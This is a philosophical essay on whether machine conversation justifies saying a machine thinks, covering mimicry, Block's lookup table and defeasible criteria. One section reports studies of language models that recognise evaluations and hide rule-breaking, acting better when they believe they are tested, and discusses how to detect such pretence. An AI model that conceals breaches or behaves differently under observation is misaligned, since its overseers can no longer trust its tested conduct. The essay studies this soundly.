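On Schwitzgebel and Pober's account, mimicry involves a model, a mimic and a receiver. The monarch butterfly is toxic, and its colouring warns birds of this. The viceroy butterfly has similar colouring because birds that have learnt to avoid monarchs also avoid viceroys, and not because of any poison of its own. (They note that the real story is probably more complex.) A toy that says "hello" when a child switches it on has the same structure. People normally say "hello" because they intend to greet someone, whereas the toy makes the sound because children will hear it as a greeting.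 The receiver needn't be fooled. The owner of a talking parrot, for example, doesn't mistake it for a person. Resemblance alone isn't enough for mimicry. A cloud that looks like a dog isn't a mimic, because its shape has nothing to do with how people see it.

Schwitzgebel and Pober argue that large language models are mimics in this sense. Suppose that someone asks ChatGPT for the capital of California and it answers "Sacramento". From a person, the answer would show knowledge. But in the first and largest stage of training, called pretraining, the only thing that counts is how well the model's output matches human text. If the texts had been different, the answer would have been different, even if California had been the same. The argument then has three steps:

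1. When something is a mimic, the outward sign is not normally enough to justify inferring what the sign indicates in the model.
2. Many AI systems are mimics of conscious beings.
3. So we can't infer that these systems are conscious from the signs that would justify this inference about people.

This is an undercutting defeater, so it leaves open whether the mimic has the feature, just as a viceroy may be toxic to some predators. Schwitzgebel and Pober think that establishing the feature takes a further argument, either for the feature directly or to show that the sign couldn't be there without it.

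They also argue that if creatures from another planet spoke, cooperated and flew spacecraft, we should presume them to be conscious, because otherwise human beings would be inexplicably lucky to be the ones with minds. Because of its history, a robot built to copy us deserves no such presumption, even if it behaves just as well. They add that this history affects what we are justified in believing about the robot, but needn't affect whether it is conscious.

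Jonathan Birch, the philosopher who led the review of octopus sentience that Shanahan discusses, has raised a closely related difficulty that he calls the gaming problem. If an octopus tends a wound, this is some evidence that the wound hurts, and the octopus can't have learned to do it by reading descriptions of pain. A language model's training text contains many descriptions of how creatures in pain behave, and even more examples of people expressing pain, so the model can produce signs of pain whether or not it feels any. Birch infers that such signs lose most of their value as evidence in systems like this, and that researchers need to look at how the systems work. Despite its name, the gaming problem doesn't require the model to be trying to deceive anyone.

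Birch is concerned with feeling, and mimicry is a less serious problem for evidence of thought. A machine that has made a mistake in a proof may write "Oh, I see, you're right" because people write this when someone corrects them, so the phrase is very weak evidence of thought. But if the machine then repairs the proof, and nobody has repaired that proof before, it can't have copied the repair as it copied the phrase.

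Judges are also part of the problem. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, propose the term "linguistic pareidolia" for the tendency to perceive a mind behind words that resemble the products of human thought, even when the words aren't sufficient evidence of one. Ordinary pareidolia is the tendency to see faces in clouds and electric sockets. The linguistic kind can persist in people who know they are talking to a computer. Freire and colleagues argue that the impression of a mind may be much stronger than the evidence for it, but they don't claim that everyone who ascribes a psychological state to a machine is mistaken.

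That is good advice about impressions, but it doesn't count against the machine. We see a real face as quickly as we see one in a cloud, so the speed and force of an impression don't show whether it is right. A judge should therefore ignore how strongly he feels that someone is there and go by what he can check. Freire and colleagues discuss Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever's suggestion that the impression of a speaker soon fades when people talk to ELIZA but survives long conversations with language models. They answer that accuracy can decline in long conversations, and that better performance might simply strengthen the illusion. That might be so if only the impression survived, but the experts also kept finding that the machine's objections were sound.

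### Copying and learning

One might reply to the mimicry objection that people also learn to talk by copying. Schwitzgebel and Pober answer that copying alone isn't mimicry. If an adult points to an unfamiliar object and calls it a blicket, and a child repeats "blicket", she does so because she has understood what the word names. When she cries or demands food, she is directly showing that she is unhappy or hungry. The parrot Alex, who said "four corner paper" when he saw square paper, was also reporting on the paper. Children do sometimes mimic, as when a child grabs a pretend briefcase and announces that she will be late for work, but they don't learn most of their language this way.

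So what matters is why the learner keeps saying the words. Schwitzgebel and Pober admit that the answer is becoming less simple for language models. In later stages of training, developers may reward a model for correct answers or for achieving goals, and some systems use calculators and maps. Schwitzgebel and Pober think the copying in pretraining is still the main reason the systems produce sentences we can interpret, but they say their argument would no longer apply to models that learnt mainly by engaging with the world.

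The point about Sacramento is weaker than it looks. Most people outside the United States who know the capital of California learnt it from books or other people, and they would say "Los Angeles" if all their sources had, even if California had been the same. Schwitzgebel and Pober could reply that a reader trusts books as a guide to the world, whereas pretraining rewards matching the text whether or not it is true. That difference is real, but what the training rewarded doesn't settle what it produced. Suppose an impostor studied medicine for years only to pass as a doctor. If he then recognised a rare disease that his colleagues had missed, we would explain this by saying that he knew some medicine.

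Schwitzgebel and Pober allow that a mimic may acquire the real feature because that is the easiest way to produce its sign. For example, the obvious way to act reliably as if one had a long-term memory is to have one, which is why, they say, nothing like Blockhead could have evolved. Whether a mimic needs the real feature depends on how discerning the receiver is. Most receivers are easy to please, and a toy can delight a child with a single word, but only a mimic that had the feature could fool a perfectly discerning receiver. The experts fall short of that, but they are much harder to satisfy than the people who chatted with ELIZA, so their months of questioning partly answer the objection. The questioning gives some reason to think that replies like these couldn't be produced without thought, which is the sort of further argument Schwitzgebel and Pober ask for.

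The objection is weaker still where the sign and the thing itself are hard to separate. Schwitzgebel and Pober say that mimicry requires a gap between the two. If one person holds up three fingers and another copies him, the copier really is holding up three fingers, so he isn't faking anything. If three fingers are the sign of a secret club, he can mimic a member. A sound reply to a new objection resembles both cases. The reply is sound whatever produced it, but one can still ask whether the machine followed the objection. Only someone who thinks that following an objection is nothing more than replying soundly will say that there is no gap.

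Suppose that a man at a chess tournament plays excellent moves by copying a grandmaster at the next board. His opponent can expose him by making a move that nobody makes on the other board. In a sense, a machine trained on human writing has many hidden authors. When it discusses a well-known poem, it is reasonable to suspect that it is merely passing on their thoughts. That suspicion is much less reasonable when it discusses an argument that an expert invented that morning.

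A machine that passes this test may still not grasp what its words are about. In remark 282 of the *Investigations*, Wittgenstein imagines children of a tribe that has no trains who learn from others to play at trains, without knowing that the game is a copy of anything. He suggests that the game wouldn't make the same sense to them as to us. The children might play it inventively and still miss what it is about. A machine that talks about homesickness may be in the same position. This is harder to believe of a machine that writes a proof, because everything the proof is about is on the page.

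Another reply, *Perfect AI Mimicry and the Epistemology of Consciousness* (2025), extends Turing's parity argument to a machine whose behaviour nobody could distinguish from a person's, even in a lively two-way exchange. On this argument, we must suspend judgement about the consciousness of both or of neither. Like Turing's version, it assumes that our confidence in other people's consciousness rests only on their behaviour. Schwitzgebel and Pober can point out that nobody designed our neighbours to seem as if they had minds. Learning that a machine was designed this way gives us a reason to doubt its consciousness, however convincing its behaviour, but no new reason to doubt other people's.

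### What each reading takes back

People who treat behaviour as a symptom, as a defeasible criterion or as a criterion in McDowell's sense will each retract different claims when they learn which of the four cases they face.

| What the judge learns | Symptom | Defeasible criterion | McDowell's criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine pretended to agree | He drops the belief that it agreed, and has better evidence than before that it thinks | The pretence defeats the criterion for agreeing, but not the criterion for thinking | It only seemed to meet the criterion for agreeing, but really met the criterion for thinking |
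| A person typed the replies | The replies are evidence of the typist's thoughts, not the machine's | The typist defeats the ascription of thought to the machine | The typist met the criterion, and the machine only seemed to |
| The machine is a mimic | He loses some of his support, depending on how often mimics without thought do so well | He loses his entitlement, unless he can show that such replies need thought | He can no longer claim to know whether it met the criterion |
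| The machine was playing the imitation game | He drops the belief that it was human, and treats its success mainly as evidence of skill at seeming human | He drops the belief that it was human, and keeps its sensible replies as a ground for saying that it thinks | It only seemed to be recalling a human life, but may really have followed the questions |

The readings differ most over the mimic. On the symptom reading, discovering that a machine is a mimic weakens the evidence for thought by some degree. On the defeasible reading, the discovery gives the sceptic the special reason for doubt that he lacked, so the judge has to show that the machine's replies could not have come from copying alone. Everybody who judges existing language models knows from the start that they learnt from human text, so it is doubtful whether a judge is ever entitled to attribute thought to them without first ruling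 out copying alone.

A mimic needn't be deceiving anybody. McDowell can accept this, because appearances can mislead without a deceiver, as in the garden sprinkler case. The difficulty for him is that a mimic might have acquired the real feature while copying its signs. It would then satisfy the criterion, but a judge couldn't tell from its history or its transcript whether it did.

### Machines that seem to recognise a test

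The distinction between pretence and mimicry has a practical use, because developers now test language models for bad conduct and want to know whether the models behave as well outside the tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues showed models a thousand prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from ordinary use, and asked the models to tell them apart. The best models did much better than chance, though not as well as people.

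A model that can recognise a test might still behave the same in it. In the same year researchers at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a study of covert actions, such as breaking a rule and hiding it. The models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably in a test. The researchers found that this affected their behaviour, with covert actions becoming rarer when the models thought they were in a test and more common when they did not.

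To say that such models pretend to be well behaved may be harmless as a description of what an observer sees. But Freire and colleagues warn that even a verb like "say" can encourage people to treat a system as a speaker with intentions, and "pretend" goes much further, because it explains the behaviour by an intention to mislead when other explanations are available. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that some of its diesel cars contained software that detected emissions tests and reduced the pollution in the exhaust during them. The cars responded to the test, but only people at Volkswagen intended to mislead anyone. As far as anyone knows, no engineer wrote a rule of this kind into the language models, so the intention can't simply be their makers'. The models may still be mimicking their training text, which contains many descriptions of people who behave better when someone is watching, and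 stories about machines that do the same.

The model's remark that it is in a test doesn't decide between these explanations, since it could have copied the remark too. The 2025 experiment gives stronger evidence of pretence, because the models' good conduct varied with their recognition of the test. We would expect this if the models were pretending, but it doesn't prove that they were. A driver who slows down when he sees a police car may want the police to believe that he always drives slowly, or he may just have remembered the speed limit.

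To establish that a model is pretending, researchers would have to show that its behaviour depends on what the testers will believe, and not only on signs that it is being tested. They could tell the model that the testers already know about a broken rule, and see whether it still hides the breach. They could also change what the testers hope to find. If the model made itself seem harmless to testers looking for harm and dangerous to testers who would otherwise shut it down, and found new ways of doing both, its conduct would be hard to explain without an intention to mislead. Mimicry could still explain some of the results, so researchers would have to keep testing the model in situations that no text describes.

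According to the argument from pretence, a model that pretends to be harmless thinks, at least about its testers and what they believe. Testers who discovered such pretence would therefore also have discovered that the model thinks. So people who worry that a model is literally deceiving its testers can't also hold that it merely copies the outward signs of thought.

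## What happens when something is learned later

Discovering that a machine has been pretending leaves the claim that it thinks standing, but other discoveries threaten that claim directly. Suppose that the experts have announced that their machine thinks, and that within a year one of these things comes to light:

- A person was typing the replies.
- The machine looks up its replies in an enormous stored table.
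- The machine starts to converse badly.
- Machines that converse as well as this one prove to be common, and most of them don't think.

Any of these discoveries would make careful experts reconsider their verdict that the machine thinks. A discovery rebuts the verdict if it is a reason to believe the machine doesn't think, and undercuts it if it removes their reason for believing it does. It isn't always obvious which a discovery does, and some do both.

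### The typist

Moor used the example of a hidden operator to show how new evidence can outweigh the evidence from a Turing test. If we learned that a person had run the machine by remote control, he wrote in a passage that Oppy and Dowe quote, "reassessment is called for". Everyone would agree, whether they take conversation to be a criterion or a symptom of thought.

By itself, however, finding the typist only undercuts the verdict. An audience that learns that a singer was miming to someone else's recording loses its reason for thinking that she can sing, but plenty of people who mime can sing. Similarly, the machine might have thoughts of its own that never reached the screen. This idea seems silly only because we imagine the technician opening the box and finding nothing but a screen and a cable. That finding rebuts the verdict, because nobody believes that a screen and a cable can think.

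The two findings no longer go together if the box contains a working program and the typist took over only when it got stuck. Suppose the logs show that he wrote one reply in twenty. The experts can't keep 95% of their confidence, because he is most likely to have written the replies that impressed them most, such as the repair to the proof. They would have to reread the transcripts alongside the logs.

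Learning about the typist gives the experts no reason to trust conversation less as a basis for saying that someone thinks, because they were wrong only about who was speaking.

### Block's table

The stored table comes from Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), which attacks the idea that intelligence, meaning the possession of thought or reason, is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. To make this idea as strong as he could, Block framed it as a capacity rather than a tendency, so that people who are paralysed, or who prefer to seem stupid, still count as intelligent. He also granted, for the sake of argument, that someone could define "sensible" without assuming what needs explaining.

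He then describes a machine for conversations of up to an hour. English has a finite number of words, so only finitely many strings of sentences can be typed in that time. A very large and clever team, with a very large grant, picks out all the strings that read as a conversation in which at least one party talks sensibly. To make the replies convincing, the team might give those that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. The machine then works as follows:

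1. The interrogator types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds all the stored strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
3. The interrogator types C.
4. The machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence, and so on.

In another version, the team stores a tree with one sensible reply to each thing the interrogator might say, and a new branch for each thing he might say next. This avoids storing the same openings repeatedly.

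The machine replies sensibly whatever anyone says to it, so it is intelligent according to the definition. Block thinks it has no intelligence at all, and gives two reasons that are easy to confuse. One is that the intelligence in its replies belongs to the team that wrote them. If the machine makes a clever pun, somebody on the team thought of that pun. Block compares the machine with a two-way radio, which also gives sensible replies because there is an intelligent person at the other end. But that person hears the questions, whereas the team wrote all its replies before the conversation began.

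Block argues that if engineers gave a machine general ways of learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own, just as a child's intelligence is its own although its parents worked hard to produce it. This is his answer to the possible objection that any machine borrows its intelligence from its makers.

His other reason is that looking things up is too simple a process to be thinking. In a footnote he imagines that the same table came about by cosmic accident, without any authors. He says it would be no more intelligent, because its processing would still be of the most elementary kind. It lacks a "richness" that intelligence requires. He admits that he can't say much about what this richness is, but he thinks he doesn't have to, since one could reject a definition of life that implied paper clips were alive without having a better definition.

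These reasons defeat the experts' verdict in different ways. In Block's story, a man plays chess against two grandmasters at once and passes each one's moves on to the other. Once we learn this, his brilliant games are no longer evidence of his intelligence, but he might still be a genius. So the point about borrowing undercuts the verdict without showing that it is false. To show that, Block needs the claim that such simple processing can't be thinking, and his argument for that claim is less developed.

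McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, challenges that claim. He observes that almost everyone who hears Block's argument accepts it, and suggests that they should compare a person with the whole table, not with the trivial program that searches it. He asks us to allow that cognitive science may one day produce a program that models a human mind, or at least everything in it except conscious experience. Programmers have rules for transforming a program into a faster one that gives the same results. Applying such rules to the model of the mind could produce Block's table, even though no team had ever imagined the replies. McDermott thinks that if we ascribe mental states to the model, we should also ascribe them to the table, which would have the same intelligence but a shorter lifespan.

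This shows that the table's history matters more than Block allowed, but I doubt it shows that the table thinks while it is talking. A shop assistant who reads prices including tax from a printed list isn't calculating them, because a person or program did that when the list was made. Similarly, transforming the model into a table means settling its reply to every question in advance, and if that takes thought, the thought seems to belong to the making of the table. McDermott could answer that it is arbitrary to care when the work was done. Experts who found such a table would therefore clearly have lost their reason for saying that the machine thinks, and could say, with somewhat less confidence, that it doesn't.

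### A defeater that cannot exist

No expert will ever find such a table, because it would be too big. Block made a rough estimate of its size. There are about 10<sup>30</sup> grammatical English sentences of twenty words. He supposed, arbitrarily, that 10<sup>15</sup> of them make sense and that an hour's conversation contains a hundred sentences.

McDermott counted more carefully. He let the judge type up to 500 characters at a time, but allowed only the 10,000 most common words, a few invented ones and a little punctuation, to exclude gibberish. The judge could still type about 10<sup>367</sup> different things in a single turn, and the table needs an entry for each. For comparison, he measured the observable universe in cubes whose sides are one Planck length, a distance far smaller than any particle.

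| What is counted | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| Planck-sized cubes in the observable universe | 10<sup>185</sup> |
| Things a judge might type in one turn (McDermott) | 10<sup>367</sup> |
| Hour-long strings of sentences (Block) | 10<sup>1500</sup> |
| Nodes in a tree for fifty exchanges (McDermott's 2013 draft) | 10<sup>17500</sup> |
| The same, in the published version that Oppy and Dowe cite | 10<sup>22278</sup> |

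The last two figures differ enormously, but both are hopelessly large. In *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), Shieber reports a calculation based on how much information a region of space-time can hold and transmit, and concludes that a memorising machine could pass a Turing test of no more than a few seconds. Tipler's estimate of the power needed to run a test-passing program by hand from books rules out another way of faking conversation.

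Block replies that he needs only a logically possible machine, since he is attacking a claim about the concept of intelligence. He adds that physics may not rule out the table. If matter in some part of the universe is infinitely divisible, the table might fit into a space the size of a head, and creatures the size of electrons could do the recording. Jack Copeland and Proudfoot, whom McDermott quotes, answer that Turing claimed only that, in the actual world, a machine that does well in the game thinks.

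Block's reply works against anyone who claims that sensible conversation guarantees thought, but those who take conversation to be a defeasible criterion never claimed that. Two strangers could conceivably have the same ten fingerprints, so a set of prints on a window doesn't entail that a particular man was there. That possibility doesn't make the prints weaker evidence, and it gives a detective no reason to hesitate. Likewise, someone judging whether a machine thinks has no reason to hesitate over a defeater that cannot exist.

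Block's table also affects the defeasible reading. Anyone who agrees that the table doesn't think accepts that facts about how replies are produced can count against saying that a speaker thinks. They then have to ask whether other possible mechanisms would count in the same way.

Block suggests that a machine needn't converse perfectly to do as well as most people, who misread sentences, get bored and ramble. It might manage with a small number of stored trees and a bag of tricks like ELIZA's. McDermott thinks many people go wrong here. They have seen a trivial chatbot, they vaguely imagine one ten times as long, and they conclude that a trivial program could pass the Turing test. He says anyone who believes this should produce the program. In 2013 he also thought it obvious that no chatbot could pass. Jones and Bergen's 2025 results have made that remark out of date, at least for five-minute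 games, but the programs that did well in their experiment were language models, not bags of tricks.

Block also describes a computer that calculates the path of every particle in someone's body and moves a robot accordingly. The robot would do whatever that person would do, including philosophy, but Block thinks the computer would only be calculating paths. It wouldn't need an ever-growing table, since it would solve the same equations repeatedly. Block says only that the machine is arguably unintelligent and that his case against it is incomplete.

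Oppy and Dowe conclude that if any such mere simulation is possible, passing need not be a criterion of intelligence. This follows because they explain a criterion in terms of entailment. Baker and the early Wright need not accept the conclusion, because they expect a criterion to have possible defeaters. On their account, a possible mechanism weakens the support that passing gives only when a judge has some reason to think he may be dealing with it.

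Experts who question a language model can be sure that they aren't dealing with Block's table. LLaMa-3.1-405B, one of the models in Jones and Bergen's experiment, has 405 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted in training. That is about 4 × 10<sup>11</sup>, so it can't contain an entry for each of the 10<sup>367</sup> things a judge might type next. It must answer new questions by a method that needs far less storage. McDermott mentions a proposal by Dowe and Alan Hájek that the test require a program to be of reasonable size, so that it has to compress its information about the world.

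Block would regard this as conceding his point. When critics suggested that intelligence means replying sensibly without a combinatorially explosive search, he answered that they had put a condition on what happens inside, as he wanted them to admit. He is right, but a defender of the defeasible reading can admit this without much loss. What happens inside a machine may defeat its behaviour as a ground for attributing thought without being part of that ground. Similarly, a witness's poor eyesight can discredit his testimony, but a jury may believe him without first seeing an optician's report.

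### When the machine talks badly

Suppose that in the spring the machine starts to contradict itself, loses track of arguments and accepts a proof that one equals two. The experts can discover this without opening the machine, and the new behaviour counts against the behaviour they saw before. Wright similarly says that the claim that Jones is in pain is defeated if his later behaviour disconfirms it or merely leaves it unclear.

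The experts need to know why the machine is failing. If a component broke in March, they have no reason to doubt that the machine thought during the winter, just as a professor's stroke doesn't show that he never understood his subject. Perhaps they should stop saying that it still thinks.

If only the questions have changed, the failures do affect the earlier verdict. Oppy and Dowe say that even great confidence from many long sessions could be overturned by a series of short ones in which the machine does much worse than chance against people who keep using the same strategy to expose it. But a strategy may reveal that something is a machine without showing any lack of thought. An interrogator who asks for the product of two twelve-digit numbers and gets it at once learns that he isn't talking to an ordinary person, but not that the machine can't think.

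If the experts change the names in a problem that the machine has just solved, and it answers with nonsense, this undercuts their belief that it understood the problem. If this keeps happening with many kinds of problem, it rebuts the claim that the machine can follow an argument, because someone who regularly fails in this way can't follow arguments. The experts would then be withdrawing their verdict on the same kind of grounds as they gave it. They would also have to judge the machine by human standards, since people who undoubtedly think also accept bad proofs, especially when they are tired.

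Some failures might point to a particular mechanism. A table made for an hour's conversation contains no replies for use after that hour. Block replies that people can't converse for ever either, since nobody could pass a test that lasted five hundred years, but the experts talked to their machine for months. McDermott adds that the judges must not compare notes, because the same table is used in every conversation. In the tree version, two experts who typed exactly the same words would get the same replies. That would make the experts want to look inside, though it wouldn't prove that there was a table, since many programs always give the same output for the same input.

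### Many machines that talk without thinking

The last discovery is about other machines. Wright worried about discoveries of this kind, in which a ground that can fail turns out to fail often. He says people have probably come to rely on grounds that seldom mislead them, but this doesn't ensure that they have chosen well in any particular case, or that those grounds will stay reliable.

Wright concedes in a note that his example would fail if very many people faked toothache, since that might be a reason to doubt Jones. He thinks discredited symptoms make the point more clearly. People once took premature baldness as a sign of virility. When a sign like this proves unreliable, people stop relying on it, but they needn't form any opinion about whether a particular bald man is virile.

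Discovering that most fluent machines don't think would undercut the experts' verdict that their machine thinks. If the proportion is high enough, the discovery would also rebut that verdict. Suppose nine out of ten machines that have passed months of expert questioning don't think. Then the experts' machine probably doesn't think either, unless they know something special about it. If those machines had only passed five-minute chats, the experts could reasonably say that theirs had passed a much harder test.

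A common reply to Wright is that such failures can't be general, because the ideas of pretence and illusion depend on genuine cases. There couldn't be a country in which every coin had always been counterfeit, since the coins would have nothing to be counterfeits of. Similarly, the reply goes, people could not have the idea of shamming toothache unless toothache behaviour usually went with toothache.

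Wright calls this reply "a false hope". It might succeed if defeating a criterion always meant finding that the claim was false, because frequent defeat would then strain the meaning of "toothache". But people can also defeat a criterion by taking the claim back or no longer making it. A school matron might meet so many shammers that she stops saying of any boy that he has toothache, or that he hasn't, and sends them all to the dentist. Nothing in the meaning of the word prevents this. Wright adds that if the world is awkward enough, the conditions that give the word its meaning may wear away.

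The reply helps even less with machines. The word "think" does need genuine cases, but human beings provide them. Every fluent machine could lack thought while "think" kept its present meaning, just as all the flowers in a hotel can be plastic as long as real ones grow somewhere. So the meaning of the word doesn't show that fluent machines must mostly think.

It is harder to see how anyone would make the discovery. Talking to these machines couldn't reveal that they don't think, since they all talk well. Investigators would have to look inside them one by one and find human typists, or some mechanism that everyone agrees is incompatible with thought. ELIZA has such a mechanism but soon talks badly, and Block's table, which would also qualify, can't exist. People disagree about whether the mechanisms of the machines that do talk well exclude thought. Until they agree, the possibility of wholesale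 defeat is a reason for caution about fluent machines, but nobody has shown that it has happened.

### Taking back a verdict and changing a word

Block considers the objection that he has only changed the meaning of "intelligent". It says that we normally treat a speaker's inputs and outputs as the criterion of intelligence, and that Block wants to add a new criterion about what goes on inside. If the objection is right, experts who find Block's table and stop calling the machine intelligent are using the word in a new way and not correcting a mistake, just as doctors were when they started to call only infections with a certain bacillus "angina".

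His answer is that our ordinary concept already allows for misleading performance. People who stop admiring the man with the two grandmasters haven't changed what they mean by a good chess player. This seems right, and it suggests a way to tell whether someone is applying a word as before or changing its use. We can ask what the experts would have said if they had been told of the discovery in advance. They would have said at once that a machine with a hidden typist isn't thinking, and most people answer almost as quickly about the table. In both cases the experts would be applying the word as they already understood it. If someone had described how a language model works, they would have disagreed with each other, and some would have had no answer. So if they later learn how the model works and deny on that basis that it thinks, they are partly deciding how to use the word.

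Block also appeals to the philosopher Hilary Putnam's account of words for natural kinds, such as "gold" and "tiger". According to Putnam, something can look like a typical member of a kind but not belong to it, because its inner nature differs from that of most things people have called by that word. A prospector who learns that his yellow nuggets are iron pyrites doesn't change the meaning of "gold" when he stops calling them gold. So on this account, denying a word to something that meets the usual criteria doesn't by itself show that the word's meaning has changed.

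Another of Block's examples counts against the idea that "think" works like "gold". If it did, an inner mechanism could become the criterion of thought, and scientists would find out what happens in people when they think and look for the same process in the machine. Block imagines that we meet Martians who behave just as we do, and that psychologists from both planets then discover that Martian minds work on quite different principles. He says it would be crude human chauvinism to conclude that Martians aren't intelligent. Yet a metal that looked like gold but had a quite different inner structure would not be gold. If he is right about the Martians, "think" doesn't work as "gold" does, and the reason to deny that the table thinks is that it does so little, not that it differs from us.

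Block also doubts that all the devices that talk sensibly without thinking have any interesting kind of processing in common. The doctors in Wittgenstein's example had a single bacillus to look for. If Block is right, there is no such common mechanism to find among thinkers or among these devices. Engineers' findings could still count against particular machines, but no mechanism could replace behaviour as the criterion of thought in the way the bacillus replaced the inflamed throat.

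Beran gives another reason to doubt the comparison with medicine. People knew quite clearly what they meant by "consumption" long before scientists renamed it tuberculosis and began to study its inner processes, so the scientists were finding out more about something already familiar. He thinks we have no equally clear picture of what it would be for a machine to think, so it is uncertain whether experiments can simply tell us more about it. He also observes that people who work on AI use words like "thinking" in their own ways, which change faster than everyone else's. An inner mechanism might therefore become a criterion in laboratories while other people went on judging by conversation, and the two groups could then disagree about a machine without either being mistaken.

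We would treat the same discovery differently if it were about us. Block asks what he would say if human beings turned out to work like his table. He isn't sure, though he says that if "intelligence" refers to whatever goes on in human beings, he would have to admit that the table was intelligent. He compares the question to asking an atheist what he would say if he turned out to be God. But it is hard to imagine anyone concluding that people had never thought. We would be much more likely to conclude that looking things up could be a way of thinking. So a discovery that defeats the claim that a machine thinks would not defeat the claim that people think. We should expect this if Winch is right that we never inferred from criteria that people think.

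### The verdict in hindsight

If the experts announced in January that their machine thinks, and one of the four discoveries came in December, they would want to know whether they had been wrong to make the announcement.

On the symptom reading, the verdict that the machine thinks was probable given the evidence in January but is improbable given the evidence in December. If the experts learned that a person had been typing the machine's replies, their January estimate needn't have been wrong, just as rain doesn't show that a forecaster who gave a 90 per cent chance of a dry day miscalculated. But if they learned that most fluent machines don't think, the estimate was wrong. The experts had assumed that machines without thought seldom talk so well, and this was already false in January.

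On the defeasible reading, the experts were entitled to their verdict in January but no longer are. If they were careful, they were not at fault, even though the verdict was false. The discovery about other machines is again harder for this reading to handle. Suppose that in January, unknown to anyone, most fluent machines already lacked thought. A defender of the reading may say that the experts were still entitled to their verdict, since nobody could have known. That is fair to the experts, but it makes conversation look less like necessarily good evidence and more like evidence that nobody yet had reason to distrust. Or he may say that conversation was only ever a criterion of thought in people, not in machines. He would then have to accept that the experts could be wrong about the criteria for a word without misunderstanding the word.

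McDowell would say that if the machine wasn't thinking, the experts never knew that it was, even before December. The machine had only seemed to meet the criterion, and the experts were mistaken but blameless. This is a natural description of the typist case. It is less helpful when a discovery only undercuts the verdict. If the experts learn that most fluent machines don't think, theirs may still be an exception, and if it is, McDowell would say that it really met the criterion in January. The experts would have to stop claiming to know that it thinks, but they couldn't say whether they had known it before.

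This position is uncomfortable, but it can arise in ordinary life. A man sees himself lock his front door, and by evening his family has persuaded him that he often imagines such things. If he did lock it, he probably knew that morning that he had, though he can no longer claim to know it. He can go home and try the door, however, while the experts may have no comparable check.
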